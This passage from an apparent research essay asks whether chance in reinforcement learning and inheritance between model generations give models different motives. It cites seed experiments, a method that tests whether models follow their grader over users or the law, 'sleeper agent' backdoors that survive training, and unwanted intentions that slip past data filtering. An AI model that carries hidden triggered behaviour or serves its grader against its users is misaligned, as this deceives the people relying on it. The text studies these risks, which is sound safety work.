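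Zhong's runs are the most direct evidence that accidents of training can lead the same starting model to develop very different characters. But they probably exaggerate the effect of accidents in ordinary training. The model graded its own answers, so an early shift in its character could change what it rewarded and thereby reinforce itself. An outside grader would apply the same standard in every run. Each update also used only 64 answers, which left more room for chance. Zhong describes the work as a toy project and did not test which design choices mattered.

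Experiments with outside graders give mixed results. In each of Barzdukas and colleagues' main experiments, the runs agreed, but in the hint experiment some runs learned to copy hints and others learned to calculate. These samples are too small to rule out rare outcomes. If five runs all give the same result, the chance of a different one could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out an outcome that occurs in one run out of 20, researchers would need about 59 runs that all agree.

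Yuchen (2026) reports in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a short early part of training is enough to extrapolate the final change in a model's weights. Experiments on 13 language models and 10 algorithms supported the regularities that the extrapolation relies on. A training method that uses it was up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. The finding does not settle whether accidents of training have lasting effects. Repeated runs should end up alike if the task and the starting model set the early direction, but if the early samples set it, chance features of those samples could have a lasting influence. Comparing the early directions of runs with different seeds would help decide between these explanations.

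No published study measures how much the motives of large commercial models vary between full training runs that differ only in their seed. Such an experiment would be expensive and would need a reliable way to measure motives. One candidate is the method of Apollo Research and OpenAI that vigji tried to replicate. It uses synthetic documents to teach a model that its grader's preferences conflict with those of its users or with the law, then tests which the model follows. Researchers have used it to compare stages of training and could also use it to compare seeds.

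Researchers also haven't directly tested whether a planted trait that doesn't affect reward survives reinforcement learning in a language model. Geodesic proposes fine-tuning a model to show a harmless quirk, such as calling software bugs goblins, in some share of its attempts, and then training it on a task where the quirk doesn't affect reward. Repeating this with different starting shares would show whether common quirks take over and rare ones disappear, as the toy model predicts. Geodesic also asks whether developers could check the first few steps of a run and restart it if those steps went badly.

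The closest evidence is about other kinds of trait. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on solutions that took varied approaches with models fine-tuned on more similar ones. After both groups went through the same reinforcement learning, correct answers from the first group still varied more in wording. But the reinforcement learning lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and variety of wording is very different from a motive. Barzdukas and colleagues also cite work on "sleeper agents", models with planted bad behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The behaviour survived reinforcement learning when the training prompts didn't include the trigger. Training never sampled the behaviour, so its survival is weak evidence about traits that appear in every attempt and share the credit for success.

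### Inheritance by later models

Habits can pass from one model to the next through training data, as the goblin habit did at OpenAI. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that this data can include the earlier model's successful answers and reasoning. An accidental habit in one model could therefore become one of the next model's starting tendencies.

Suppose each generation inherits the previous one's final mixture of two motives, and chance then typically shifts their log-odds by 0.2 in either direction. After five generations, an initially even mixture would typically drift to about 61% to 39%. A steady pressure of the same size in one direction would shift it to 73% to 27%. Accidents can therefore accumulate through inheritance, but more slowly than consistent pressures.

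One objection is that developers choose these answers for their correctness, not for the motives behind them. Forethought replies that unwanted traits can pass through such selection. In one experiment it cites, a model picked up its teacher's intentions even though researchers had removed every example in which the teacher acted on them. In another, a liking for some target passed to a new model even though the filter had been told what to look for. Engels and Nanda, who found such filtering unreliable for traits of a Gemini model, add that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher model has it, perhaps from reinforcement learning. However, the teacher mattered less for one of their three traits, a tendency to express negative emotion.

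If many online articles describe a chatbot's quirks, its successor's pre-training data will include them, and the successor may imitate those quirks, though later training could weaken the effect. Users might also lead a developer to keep an accidental habit that it could easily remove. OpenAI found it hard to retire GPT-4o because people had become attached to its manner, and companies that build software on a model come to rely on how it behaves.

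Forethought expects that developers will be able to reverse narrow, easily noticed habits by training on examples of the opposite behaviour. Broad attitudes and goals could take much longer to change, partly because developers would need to recognise them across many situations.
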